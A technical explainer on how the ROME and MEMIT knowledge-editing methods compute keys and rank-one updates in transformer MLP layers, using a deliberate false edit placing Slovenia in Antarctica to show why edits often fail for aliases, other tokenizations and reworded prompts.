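# Key vectors in ROME and MEMIT and why edits miss aliases, other tokenizations and reworded prompts

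## What locate-then-edit methods change in a language model

Knowledge editing changes a fact that a trained language model reproduces, without training the model again. A language model uses a very large set of numbers, its weights, to turn a piece of text into a probability for every possible next piece. Locate-then-edit methods pick a place in the network that supposedly holds the fact and change the weights there. The two main ones are ROME and MEMIT. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which rewrites a single fact in a single layer of the network. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) followed with MEMIT, which can write thousands of facts at once and spreads each change over several layers.

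ROME and MEMIT both treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. *Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a deliberately false edit. An ordinary model completes "Slovenia belongs to the continent of" with "Europe". The subject is Slovenia, the relation is membership of a continent, and the object is Europe, which the edit replaces with Antarctica. The model is very unlikely to have learned this falsehood in training, so an answer of "Antarctica" almost certainly comes from the edit. The edit nearly always works on the original prompt, but it often fails when the prompt uses "Republic of Slovenia" instead or when a long unrelated passage comes first. Explaining these failures requires knowing how the network is built and what the edit changes in it.

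### Tokens, layers and the two matrices of an MLP

A language model processes text as tokens, chunks from a fixed vocabulary that are often shorter than a word. In an example from Yan and colleagues, "Slovenia" consists of two tokens, "Sloven" and "ia". The last subject token, the final token of the subject's name in the prompt, is therefore "ia". This fragment alone doesn't identify Slovenia, since Austria and Bulgaria end in the same two letters, but the model soon combines it with information from the tokens before it.

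It first replaces each token with a vector, the embedding, and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers (48 of them in GPT-2 XL, the model in the original ROME experiments). Each layer adds two things to the vector at each token, an attention output $a$ and an MLP output $m$:

$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. The stream does no processing itself, and what a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

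Attention moves information between tokens. In GPT-style models, a token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens. The vector at "ia" can therefore depend on "Sloven" and anything before it, but not on "belongs to the continent of", which comes afterwards. Two prompts that are identical up to the end of the name produce exactly the same vectors at "ia", however they continue, while differences before the name generally change those vectors.

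The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) handles each token separately. Its first matrix expands the vector, typically to four times as many dimensions, a simple nonlinear function then acts on each coordinate, and a second matrix brings the result back to the original size:

$$m = W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}\,x)$$

Here $x$ is the rescaled input from the stream and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. In the editing literature, the vector $\sigma(W_{in}\,x)$, which enters the second matrix, $W_{out}$, is called the key, and the output vector is called the value. These are unrelated to the keys and values in attention modules. ROME and MEMIT change only $W_{out}$.

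*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the simplest case of how a matrix could hold a fact. Suppose one coordinate of the key is large whenever the text concerns the Golden Gate Bridge, and one coordinate of the output represents "in San Francisco". A single large weight connecting the two coordinates then encodes where the bridge is. Real networks are rarely this simple, and ROME doesn't assume that they are. It relies on an older, more general idea in which keys and values are whole vectors, spread over many coordinates.

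### The second matrix as a memory

Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson both described the linear associative memory in 1972. The version in Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, starts from a set of keys $k_1, k_2, \ldots$ that have length one and are all perpendicular to each other. To store a value $v_i$ for each key, add up the products:

$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^T$$

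Multiplying $W$ by one of the keys, $k_j$, gives $\sum_i v_i (k_i^T k_j)$. Every product $k_i^T k_j$ is zero except the one where $i = j$, which is one, so the result is exactly $v_j$. This works for at most as many pairs as the key has coordinates, because there are no more mutually perpendicular directions. For larger collections, Kohonen chose the $W$ that minimises the total squared error, $\sum_i \lVert v_i - W k_i \rVert^2$. Retrieval is then approximate, and the stored pairs interfere with each other somewhat.

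Bau and colleagues wanted to overwrite one entry in such a memory while disturbing the others as little as possible. They did this by adding to $W$ a rank-one matrix, the product of a column vector and a row vector. The row vector depends only on the edited entry's key and the overall statistics of the keys, so the new value affects only the column vector. They used such edits in image-generating networks to make trees grow out of church towers and put hats on horses. ROME applies the same operation to a language model, with Slovenia's key in place of the tower's.

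A memory of this sort differs from a database in one respect that matters a great deal here. A database returns a record for the exact name and otherwise nothing. A matrix returns something for every vector. In the simplest case, where the edit adds $v k^T$ with $k$ of length one, another key $q$ of length one retrieves $(k^T q)\,v$: all of the inserted change if the two coincide, half of it if their inner product is 0.5, none if they are perpendicular. Yan and colleagues call this fuzzy retrieval. (ROME's actual update uses a corrected measure of similarity.)

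Any matrix fits this description, so the description alone gives no reason to think that an MLP stores facts about countries. *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) reviews a theorem by Irie and colleagues that gives the memory view some mathematical support. The theorem shows that a linear layer trained by gradient descent produces the same outputs as its starting weights plus a key–value memory, in which the keys are the inputs the layer received in training and the values are the corresponding error signals. But a set of error signals is not the same as an entry that pairs Slovenia with Europe, and whether particular layers contain such entries is an empirical question.

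### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues looked for the place using a procedure called causal tracing. They took 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, completes correctly, and ran the model on each statement three times. In the clean run, they recorded every internal vector. In the corrupted run, they added enough random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens that the model could mostly no longer identify the subject. In the third run, they added the noise again, but restored the clean run's vector at one token and one layer before continuing the computation. If the correct answer became more likely again, the restored vector carried information used to produce it. For the Slovenia prompt, the noise would fall on "Sloven" and "ia", "Europe" would become less likely, and restoring a vector at "ia" might bring back some of its probability.

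On average, the noise cut the probability of the correct object from about 27% to about 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points according to Meng and colleagues. Restoring a single vector at the last subject token, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had large effects, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from them. The new finding was the strong effect at the end of the subject's name, well before the prediction.

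They then restored only the outputs of MLP modules, or only those of attention modules. Restoring a single module had hardly any effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, the MLP effect peaked at 6.6 points and the attention effect at 1.6. Each of these figures comes from restoring ten layers, whereas the 8.7 came from restoring one vector, so they shouldn't be read as shares of it. Another experiment gave more direct evidence for the role of the MLPs. When Meng and colleagues froze the MLP outputs at their corrupted values, restoring a clean vector in the lowest layers no longer helped, while restoring one in higher layers worked about as well as before. Freezing the attention outputs made no comparable difference.

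From this they hypothesized that MLP modules in the middle layers receive an encoding of the subject at its last token and output properties of that subject, which accumulate in the residual stream. Attention in the higher layers would then copy those properties to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. The pattern holds on average but has exceptions. For example, when the model places the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric in Tokyo, it depends on "Mitsubishi" and hardly at all on "Electric", the last word of the subject. Still, when Meng and colleagues tried ROME at many combinations of layer and token, edits worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers, as expected from the hypothesis.

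The evidence looks weaker for individual facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and compared the traces with the success of ROME edits at different layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the new object's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in that score, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%. Many facts appeared to be stored outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, but the edits still scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last.

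The early MLP effect also does not appear in every family of models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the tracing on GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek models. GPT and LLaMA showed the effect, but in the Qwen model and a DeepSeek model derived from Qwen, attention in the earliest layers mattered more. The evidence is somewhat mixed, since severing those attention layers barely reduced the effect. Choe and colleagues concluded that severing was too weak an intervention. When they instead set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero, the results again indicated that attention mattered more.

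It seems best to separate the method from the explanation that motivated it. ROME can make a model place Slovenia in Antarctica whether or not the edited matrix was where the model stored "Europe". Yan and colleagues argue that in any case an edit adds a new association to the memory without removing the old one. On that account, the edit works only when enough of the new value is retrieved to outweigh the old association.

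### How researchers score an edit

Researchers use three standard tests for an edit. Efficacy is whether the edit works on the prompt used to make it, here "Slovenia belongs to the continent of". Generalization is whether it works on reworded prompts for the same fact, such as "The continent on which Slovenia lies is". Specificity is whether answers about other subjects stay the same, so the model should still place Croatia in Europe.

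Most of the evidence comes from two datasets. CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built for the ROME paper, has 21,919 records. Each gives a false object for a real subject, along with two paraphrases and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects that share the original object. The older zsRE (Zero-Shot Relation Extraction) consists of questions with true answers, each with one paraphrase and one unrelated fact. Its specificity test is lenient because the unrelated facts are random, while an edit to Slovenia is most likely to damage facts about neighbouring subjects such as Croatia or Austria.

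Hase and colleagues point out that the paraphrase prompts in CounterFact keep the exact wording of the subject and put unrelated text in front. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", one paraphrase is "Shayna does this and Yossel goes still and dies. Danielle Darrieux, a native". This changes both how the prompt asks for the fact and what precedes the name. Because the name itself stays the same, a high paraphrase score on CounterFact is no evidence that an edit works for an alias (another name for the same subject), such as "Republic of Slovenia" for Slovenia.

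The definition of "success" also varies between benchmarks. On CounterFact it usually means that the new object is more likely than the old one after the edit, while on zsRE the new object must be the most likely of all continuations. Suppose the edited model gives the new object "Antarctica" a probability of 4%, the old object "Europe" 3% and the word "the" 30%. The edit would count as a success on CounterFact but a failure on zsRE, and a user would not see "Antarctica" in the output.

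Scores under the two rules can differ widely. In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues applied ROME 10,000 times in a row to GPT-J, far more edits than it was designed for. Efficacy was 50.2% on CounterFact under the comparison rule and 21.0% on zsRE under the ranking rule, though the datasets may account for some of the difference. All three CounterFact scores were within half a point of 50%, as expected from choosing at random between the old and new objects, and on zsRE the model answered only 0.9% of the unrelated questions correctly. The edits had wrecked the model, but a score of 50% makes that easy to miss. The rule probably matters for single edits too. ROME's paraphrase score on CounterFact is 96.4% for GPT-2 XL under the comparison rule, while Yan and colleagues, who require first rank, report 63.8% for Llama-2-7B.

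Newer work hasn't settled on one scoring rule. *HiEdit* (2026) uses the comparison for CounterFact and *MetaKE* (2026) uses the ranking for zsRE, while *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) defines both, calling them "larger" and "top". *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) adds exact match as an alternative to the usual comparison. *Moir* (2026) pairs the comparison with a token-by-token version of the ranking rule that uses teacher forcing. The evaluator supplies the correct earlier tokens of the answer and checks whether the model ranks the correct next token first. This can overstate success on long answers. If "Antarctica" takes three tokens, a model that gets only the first one wrong may still receive two thirds of the credit, even though it would not have started the word on its own.

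Whichever rule applies, an edited model can give the new answer only if it retrieves the new value. The altered matrix acts on the key at the last token of the name, and that key varies with the spelling of the name and the text before it. Whether the edit holds outside the benchmark therefore depends on which inputs produce a key that retrieves the new value.

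## Choosing the token and computing the key

ROME first computes the subject's key with the unedited model. It puts a short text prefix before the subject's name and runs the model up to the layer it will edit. There, it records the vector that enters the MLP's second matrix at the last token of the name. It repeats this with other prefixes and averages the vectors to get the key.

For the Slovenia edit, one of these texts might be "The weather was mild. Slovenia", and ROME would record the vector at "ia". In GPT-2 XL such a vector has 6,400 coordinates. Meng and colleagues write the average as

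$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s), \qquad k(x) = \sigma\big(W_{in}\,\gamma(a + h)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the name, $x_j$ is the $j$-th prefix, and $x_j + s$ is the prefix followed by the name. On the right, $h$ is the residual stream as it enters the layer at the last subject token, $a$ is what the layer's attention module adds to it, and $\gamma$ rescales the sum. In GPT-J, a layer's attention module and MLP run in parallel, so $a$ drops out and the key depends only on what earlier layers add to the stream.

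### Why one name has many keys

All the texts end in the same name, but the vectors at its last token differ, mainly because of attention. The attention modules that carry information from "Sloven" to "ia" also carry information from the prefix, since nothing in the architecture marks where the prefix ends and the name begins. ROME edits layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, counting from zero, so nineteen attention modules have already acted on the vector when ROME reads the key.

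Even a prefix unrelated to Slovenia changes the key somewhat, for two smaller reasons. First, GPT-2 models add a vector for each token's position to its embedding. A ten-token prefix moves "ia" from position two to position twelve, which changes its vector before any attention takes place. Second, the GPT-2 tokenizer treats a preceding space as part of a token, so it may split a name differently at the start of a text than in the middle.

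Text after the name can't change the key, so if an edit works for "Slovenia belongs to the continent of" and fails for "Slovenia is a country on the continent of", a change in the key isn't the cause. "The continent on which Slovenia lies is" puts four words before the name and generally produces a different key. Benchmarks count both kinds of paraphrase towards the same generalization score, although only paraphrases that change the text before the name test whether the edit works with a different key.

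### The prefixes in the papers and in the code

In the main text of the ROME paper, Meng and colleagues say they use 50 random prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens, which the model generates. The default settings are different. In the MEMIT paper, which uses ROME as a baseline, they report 20 prefixes for ROME, half of them 5 tokens long and half 10 tokens long.

One public version of the ROME code has the model continue each of five opening words, "The", "Therefore", "Because", "I" and "You", twice at each of two set lengths, which makes 20 prefixes. The code puts a full stop after each prefix, even if the model stopped mid-sentence, so the name may follow something like "Because the new road was." It also includes the original prompt with no prefix and gives all 21 texts equal weight. The bare key, which comes from the original prompt alone, therefore makes up just under 5% of the average.

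The code generates the prefixes once and reuses them for every edit in the same session. Edits to Slovenia and Croatia would use the same 20 prefixes, but a new session may sample different ones, which would make the key for the same edit slightly different.

The formula also joins the prefix directly to the name, while the code joins it to the whole prompt and then reads the vector at the last subject token. For the Slovenia prompt this changes nothing, because the name comes first. But one CounterFact record has the prompt "The headquarters of Gazi University is in". In the code, all 21 texts for this edit have "The headquarters of" directly before the name, so averaging can't remove the effect of those words. One of the paraphrases in the same record, "Gazi University is headquartered in", doesn't contain those three words, so they don't affect its key. The averaged key therefore still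 depends on the wording of the original prompt, more than the formula suggests.

The MEMIT paper uses the same formula and leaves the number of prefixes open. The released MEMIT code generates only five, one from each opening word, each up to ten tokens long. It also weights them differently. It first averages the five keys that have a prefix, and then averages the result with the bare key. The bare key supplies half of the final key and each prefix a tenth. Two methods with the same formula on paper thus use rather different keys. ROME's is mostly an average over short contexts, while MEMIT's stays much closer to the original prompt. (ROME's code also uses the bare key by itself in a later step, which causes problems of its own.)

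All these prefixes are short openings of English sentences. A key averaged over them may well represent "Slovenia" after another short opening, but there is less reason to expect it to do so after several paragraphs about something else. Experiments are needed to tell whether averaging helps at all.

### A separate key for each layer in MEMIT

MEMIT spreads an edit over several layers, numbers 3 to 8 in GPT-J and 6 to 10 in GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion weights. Each of these layers has its own second matrix, which receives its own vector at the last subject token, so MEMIT needs a separate key for every edited fact at every edited layer. Meng and colleagues define the key for fact $i$ at layer $l$ as

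$$k_i^l = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P} k^l(x_j + s_i), \qquad k^l(x) = \sigma\big(W_{in}^l\,\gamma(h^{l-1}(x))\big)$$

which is ROME's average over $P$ texts, repeated at each layer.

MEMIT can't compute all these keys at the start. Suppose it has found the residual stream vector at "ia" after layer 8 that would make GPT-J answer "Antarctica". It first computes the key at layer 3 and edits that layer's matrix to supply about a sixth of the required change. This edit changes the stream that enters layer 4, and therefore the key there, so MEMIT runs the texts through the edited model to get the new key. Layer 4 then supplies a fifth of what is still missing, layer 5 a quarter of the rest, and so on until layer 8 supplies whatever remains.

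For a batch of edits, MEMIT computes the layer-3 keys for all the facts, changes the layer-3 matrix once for all of them, and then moves on to layer 4. The layer-4 key for Slovenia therefore also depends slightly on how the other edits changed layer 3.

Because MEMIT spreads an edit over several layers, its effect on a differently worded query is harder to predict than ROME's. If "Republic of Slovenia" produces a somewhat different key at layer 3, it will usually retrieve less of the change there. The residual stream entering layer 4 then differs from the one MEMIT used, both because the wording is different and because part of the inserted change is missing. This can make the match in later layers worse. But a poor match at one layer need not ruin the edit, because no single layer carries all of it. The formula alone doesn't determine which effect is larger.

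### Why the last token of the name

ROME could read the key at any token of the prompt, and the code has a setting for this. One argument against using an earlier token of the name is that the model hasn't processed the whole name until the last token. At "Sloven", for example, the text could still continue as "Slovenian" or "Slovenes".

The argument doesn't always hold, since some names are clear before they end. Causal tracing pointed to "Windows" as the token that mattered for the manufacturer of "Windows Media Player", and to "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric". An edit at the last token can still work in such cases if what the altered matrix adds there reaches the end of the prompt and outweighs what comes from the earlier word.

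Tokens after the name have a different drawback, because their vectors reflect the question as well as the subject. Suppose ROME took the key from "of", the last token of "Slovenia belongs to the continent of". A prompt that ends in "lies is" would probably produce a rather different key, and the edit would not take effect. "Croatia belongs to the continent of" ends in the same five words and might produce a similar key, in which case the edit would make the model place Croatia in Antarctica as well.

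Experiments support taking the key from the last subject token. When Meng and colleagues ran ROME at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL, keys from earlier or later tokens led to poor generalization, poor specificity or both. At the last subject token, generalization peaked at layer 18.

Meng and colleagues also tried changing the attention weights in a late layer, where the model copies information to the end of the prompt. After they edited these weights to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model gave the new location on the original prompt. But when the prompt began "What is the Eiffel Tower?", it described a symbol of France, while a model edited with ROME described a symbol of Rome. This comparison is harder to interpret than the one between tokens. The attention edit used a form of fine-tuning instead of a key and a value, so it could have failed because of where the edit was made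 or how it was made.

Because the key comes from the subject, edits work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits. The same applies to an edit that places Slovenia in Antarctica. In a prompt such as "Antarctica includes the country of", the subject is Antarctica. Its last token has its own key, and there is no reason to expect that key to resemble Slovenia's.

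### The choice of layer

The edited layer has to be high enough for the vector at the last subject token to represent the whole name. Researchers who tried to decode whole words from the vector at their last token usually succeeded after three to five layers, but some words took up to 15, and 23% of multi-token words could never be decoded. These figures may not apply to GPT-J, where the MEMIT edits start at layer 3. If they do, the vectors for some names may still be incomplete at the layer where MEMIT computes its first key. Some evidence suggests that GPT-J combines a name's tokens early. When Meng and colleagues traced GPT-J, attention in the very first layers had a strong effect at the last subject token, which they attributed to the model recognizing the name as a unit.

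The layer also has to be low enough for the change to affect the answer. In GPT-2 XL, attention at the end of the prompt has its largest effect around layer 32. A change made at the name well above that layer would come too late for much of the copying from the name to the end of the prompt. Layer 18 is early enough to avoid this problem.

For MEMIT, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which range of layers to edit. They repeated the experiment with MLP outputs frozen, on 501 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. Freezing made the most difference in layers 3 to 8, so they chose those layers.

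Hase and colleagues dispute this use of tracing. They ran ROME at nine layers of GPT-J and tested, fact by fact, whether edits worked better at layers where tracing found a stronger effect. At ROME's default layer, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, so edits did very slightly worse on facts that tracing placed there. (They number this layer 6 and the MEMIT paper numbers it 5, apparently because one counts from one and the other from zero.) At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Tracing alone explained 1.6% of the variance in edit success.

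Part of this may come from the high success rate. ROME edits scored 99% on average at the default layer, which leaves little variation for tracing or anything else to explain. Every tested layer except the last averaged above 96%, so the last layer probably accounts for much of the variance that the choice of layer does explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried tasks that resemble tracing more closely. In one, called Fact Forcing, the edit has to make the model give the true answer despite noise in the subject's embeddings. Tracing predicted success on this task to some extent, but the choice of layer predicted it far better, and a fixed early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing a layer for each fact from its trace.

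So tracing the Slovenia fact would not help anyone choose a layer for editing it. The better argument for layer 18 is that it generalized best of the layers Meng and colleagues tried. The objection doesn't apply to the choice of token, because Hase and colleagues took the largest tracing effect at each layer, whichever token it came from. Their results also provide little evidence about aliases, because their main score uses the original prompt and their paraphrases always keep the exact wording of the subject. A layer that is as good as any other on those prompts could still be better or worse at giving "Slovenia" and "Republic of Slovenia" similar keys.

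### The relation comes later

The choice of token is also open to objection. One analysis of how models recall facts traced the relation, rather than the subject, through the network. Information about the relation built up at the last token that expresses it ("of" in the Slovenia prompt), from the first layer to the middle-to-late layers, and the model then extracted the object from this information. ROME and MEMIT act at an earlier token and in a lower layer, before the model has finished processing the relation.

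Because later words can't affect the key, it is the same for "Slovenia belongs to the continent of" and "Slovenia has its capital in". The altered matrix therefore adds the same vector to the stream in both cases. The edit stays confined to the continent only if later layers use the vector's information about continents in the first case and ignore it in the second. Otherwise, the edit will disturb other facts about Slovenia, and CounterFact's specificity prompts wouldn't detect this because they are about other subjects.

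A key from the last relation token could differ between the two prompts, but it would also depend more on the wording of the relation. ROME did poorly on generalization, specificity or both when it took the key from a token after the subject's name. However, ROME treats the key as an encoding of the subject, so a method designed around the relation token might do better.

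## Writing the value and predicting what other wordings retrieve

After computing the key, ROME searches for the value, a vector that makes the model answer "Antarctica" when the edited layer's MLP outputs it at the token "ia". It then changes the MLP's second matrix so that the key retrieves this vector. The change also affects what every other key retrieves, and a short calculation gives the size of the effect.

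### Finding a value that produces the new answer

ROME finds the value by trial and error, guided by gradients, before it changes any weights. It runs the model on the edit prompt behind each of its prefixes, for example "The weather was mild. Slovenia belongs to the continent of". In every run it replaces the MLP's output at "ia" with the same trial vector $z$, lets the later layers continue as usual, and then adjusts $z$. The value $v_*$ is the $z$ that minimizes

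$$L(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_{z}\,[\,o^* \mid x_j + p\,] \;+\; D_{KL}\big(P_{z}[\,\cdot \mid p'\,]\,\big\|\,P[\,\cdot \mid p'\,]\big)$$

Here $p$ is the edit prompt, $x_j$ is a prefix, $o^*$ is the new object, and $P_z$ is the model's predictions with $z$ in place. The first term is small when the model gives "Antarctica" a probability close to 1 after every prefix.

The second term is a penalty computed on another prompt, $p'$, of the form "{subject} is a", which for this edit is "Slovenia is a". The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far the trial vector moves the model's next-token predictions for $p'$ from those of the unedited model. It is zero if the predictions stay the same.

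The penalty is there because "Slovenia is a" has the same key as the edit prompt and so retrieves the same vector. The first term alone would not rule out a vector that made the model treat Slovenia as an ice shelf, since such a vector might produce "Antarctica" very reliably. Meng and colleagues call this kind of damage essence drift.

The protection is limited because it covers only one prompt, so the objective doesn't include "Slovenia has its capital in" at all. For GPT-J, the standard settings also multiply the penalty by 0.0625, so it is much weaker than the formula suggests. Some drift still occurs. After a ROME edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL wrote that Microsoft had used it for years as a standard for Microsoft Office.

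ROME searches for the value without using the key, putting $z$ directly in place of the MLP's output as if every context retrieved the value in full. The prefixes therefore help find a value that later layers can use in varied contexts, but using them doesn't test whether the keys in those contexts will retrieve it. A value may produce "Antarctica" after every prefix during the search and still fail after one of them when the output comes from the edited matrix.

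MEMIT searches for a change $\delta$ to the residual stream at the last layer it edits, again over prefixed prompts. The formula in the MEMIT paper has no penalty for "Slovenia is a". Instead, Meng and colleagues limit the length of $\delta$ to three quarters that of the original stream vector in GPT-J, and to three tenths in GPT-NeoX. Most later methods that edit several layers also compute a single change at the last one and divide it among the layers, according to *SUIT* (2025), which proposes another such method.

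### The rank-one update and the retrieved fraction

ROME next computes a new matrix $\hat W$ that returns $v_*$ for the key $k_*$. Many matrices do this, so ROME picks the one that minimizes the total squared change in the outputs for ordinary keys. Because there is no list of the keys the model learned in training, ROME uses a sample of 100,000 keys from Wikipedia text.

Write $\Delta$ for the change to the matrix and $r = v_* - Wk_*$ for the change that the edited key needs. ROME minimizes $\sum_i \lVert \Delta k_i \rVert^2$ over the ordinary keys $k_i$, subject to $\Delta k_* = r$. Setting the derivative to zero, with a vector $\Lambda$ of Lagrange multipliers for the constraint, gives

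$$\Delta\, C = \Lambda k_*^T, \qquad C = \sum_i k_i k_i^T$$

Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ and choosing $\Lambda$ to satisfy the constraint then gives ROME's update:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,k_*^T C^{-1}}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

To find what any other key $k$ retrieves from the new matrix, multiply both sides by $k$:

$$\hat W k = Wk + f(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad f(k) = \frac{k_*^T C^{-1} k}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

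A new wording with key $k$ retrieves its original output, $Wk$, plus the inserted change multiplied by the retrieved fraction $f(k)$. This fraction is 1 for the edited key. A key with a fraction of 0 is unaffected, and a negative fraction pushes the output away from the new answer. The fraction can also exceed 1. Because $f$ is linear in $k$, the fractions for the keys averaged into $k_*$ have a mean of exactly 1, so if some of these contexts retrieve less than the full change, others retrieve more.

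The numerator, $k_*^T C^{-1} k$, is the whitened similarity of the two keys. It is their inner product after both are multiplied by $C^{-1/2}$, which makes sampled keys equally large, on average, in every direction. As *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) explains, $C^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions where many existing keys are concentrated and more weight to directions where there are few. Writing into the directions with few keys disturbs fewer stored associations.

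*Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) derives the same coefficient in an analysis of how much editing one fact damages another. The damage is zero only if the two keys are perpendicular after whitening. The coefficient therefore determines both whether an edit reaches an alias and whether it changes facts about a neighbouring country.

### A worked example with two coordinates

Real keys have thousands of coordinates, but a made-up case with two is enough to show how the fraction behaves. Suppose

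$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad k_* = (2,\ 1)$$

Ordinary keys are then about twice as large in the first coordinate as in the second. For the edited key, $C^{-1}k_* = (0.5,\ 1)$ and $k_*^T C^{-1} k_* = 2$, so the fraction that a key $(a, b)$ retrieves is $0.25a + 0.5b$.

Suppose also that the logit for "Antarctica" is 4 below the logit for "Europe" before the edit and 6 above it when the model retrieves the full change. Logits are the scores that the model converts into probabilities, and a difference of 4 makes one answer about 55 times as likely as the other. If the difference rises in proportion to the fraction $f$ of the change that the model retrieves, it equals $-4 + 10f$, and "Antarctica" becomes more likely than "Europe" when $f$ exceeds 0.4.

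| Key | Coordinates | Cosine with $k_*$ | Retrieved fraction | Lead of "Antarctica" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Slovenia", as edited | (2, 1) | 1 | 1 | +6 |
| "Slovenia" in a new context | (2, 0.6) | 0.99 | 0.8 | +4 |
| "Republic of Slovenia" | (2, −0.5) | 0.76 | 0.25 | −1.5 |
| An unrelated subject | (−1, 2) | 0 | 0.75 | +3.5 |

The edit works in the new context but fails for the alias, for which "Europe" is still about 4.5 times as likely as "Antarctica". If "Europe" also started ahead by 4 for the unrelated subject, the edit changes that subject's answer too.

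Cosine similarity ranks the last two rows in the wrong order. The alias matches the edited key in the first coordinate and has the opposite sign in the second. Cosine similarity counts the first-coordinate match in full, but whitening discounts it because ordinary keys tend to be large there. The unrelated key has a large second coordinate with the same sign as in $k_*$, and the update writes mostly into that coordinate. Length also matters because doubling a key doubles its fraction, and the unrelated key is the longest of the four after whitening.

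The fraction also depends on which of the two names the edit uses. If ROME took its key from "Republic of Slovenia" and someone asked about "Slovenia", the fraction would be 0.4 rather than 0.25. The numerator is the same in both directions, but the denominator now comes from the key for "Republic of Slovenia", which has a smaller whitened length.

An update that ignored $C$ would have done better on these keys. Its fraction would be $0.4a + 0.2b$, which gives 1 for the edited key, 0.7 for the alias and 0 for the unrelated key. However, it would disturb ordinary keys more, because their average squared fraction would be 0.68 instead of 0.5. ROME's update is optimal only in that it minimizes this average. Its objective contains no term for aliases, so the edit isn't optimized to reach "Republic of Slovenia".

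Using only two coordinates exaggerates the leakage to unrelated subjects. If $C$ is an average over ordinary keys, their mean squared fraction is $1/(k_*^T C^{-1} k_*)$. When ordinary keys replace $k_*$, the denominator's average equals the number of coordinates, which is 2 here and 6,400 in GPT-2 XL. An ordinary key would therefore get a fraction of roughly 0.7 in the example but only about 1/80 in GPT-2 XL. In a real model, leakage is mainly a danger for the few keys close to the edited one, such as those that Yan and colleagues found for Michael Jordan in text about Kobe Bryant.

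The prediction about the alias is less certain than it looks in the table. The formula for $\hat W k$ is exact for the edited matrix, but the threshold of 0.4 also assumes that the alias starts from the same lead as the original name and that the lead shifts in proportion to the fraction. If "Europe" led by only 2 for "Republic of Slovenia", a fraction of 0.25 would put "Antarctica" ahead by 0.5. The shift may also not be proportional, because later layers rescale the stream and apply nonlinear functions to it, so half of the inserted change may produce more or less than half of the effect.

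### MEMIT's compromise with old memories

ROME insists that the edited key retrieves the new value exactly. MEMIT, which has to write many facts into one matrix, treats new and old associations alike and minimizes the total squared error over both. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, point out that the two methods pursue the same goal, to preserve old outputs and memorize new ones, and that ROME makes the second part a strict requirement while MEMIT allows some error. MEMIT's update is

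$$\Delta = R\,K_1^T\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the keys of the new facts, and the columns of $R$ are the changes needed in the outputs for those keys. The matrix $C_0$ is a constant $\lambda$ times the average of $kk^T$ over sampled keys. $\lambda$ is typically 15,000, which in effect weighs the new facts against 15,000 old ones. Multiplying $C$ by a constant has no effect in ROME, because the constant cancels in the fraction, but in MEMIT a larger $\lambda$ makes the change to the weights smaller.

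This is easiest to see with a single new fact. Let $s = k_*^T C_0^{-1} k_*$. Then

$$k_*^T\,(C_0 + k_*k_*^T)^{-1} = \frac{k_*^T C_0^{-1}}{1+s}$$

which one can check by multiplying both sides by $C_0 + k_*k_*^T$. The change that another key $k$ receives is therefore

$$\Delta k = \frac{s}{1+s}\,f(k)\,r$$

with the same $f(k)$ as in ROME. The edited key has $f = 1$ and so receives the fraction $s/(1+s)$, which is always below 1. Every other key loses the same proportion.

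In the worked example, $C_0 = C$ gives $s = 2$. The edited key retrieves two thirds of the change, so "Antarctica" leads by 2.7 instead of 6. The new context retrieves 0.53 of it and still succeeds with a lead of 1.3. If $C_0$ is four times as large, $s$ falls to 0.5 and the edited key retrieves only a third, so "Europe" stays ahead even on the original prompt. As $\lambda$ rises, the contexts with the lowest fractions fail first and the edited prompt fails last.

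As Meng and colleagues increased $\lambda$ in GPT-J, efficacy and generalization fell, while specificity and fluency rose. The combined score was best with $\lambda$ around 10,000. These trends fit the formula, although the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the shrinking fraction from other effects of a weaker edit.

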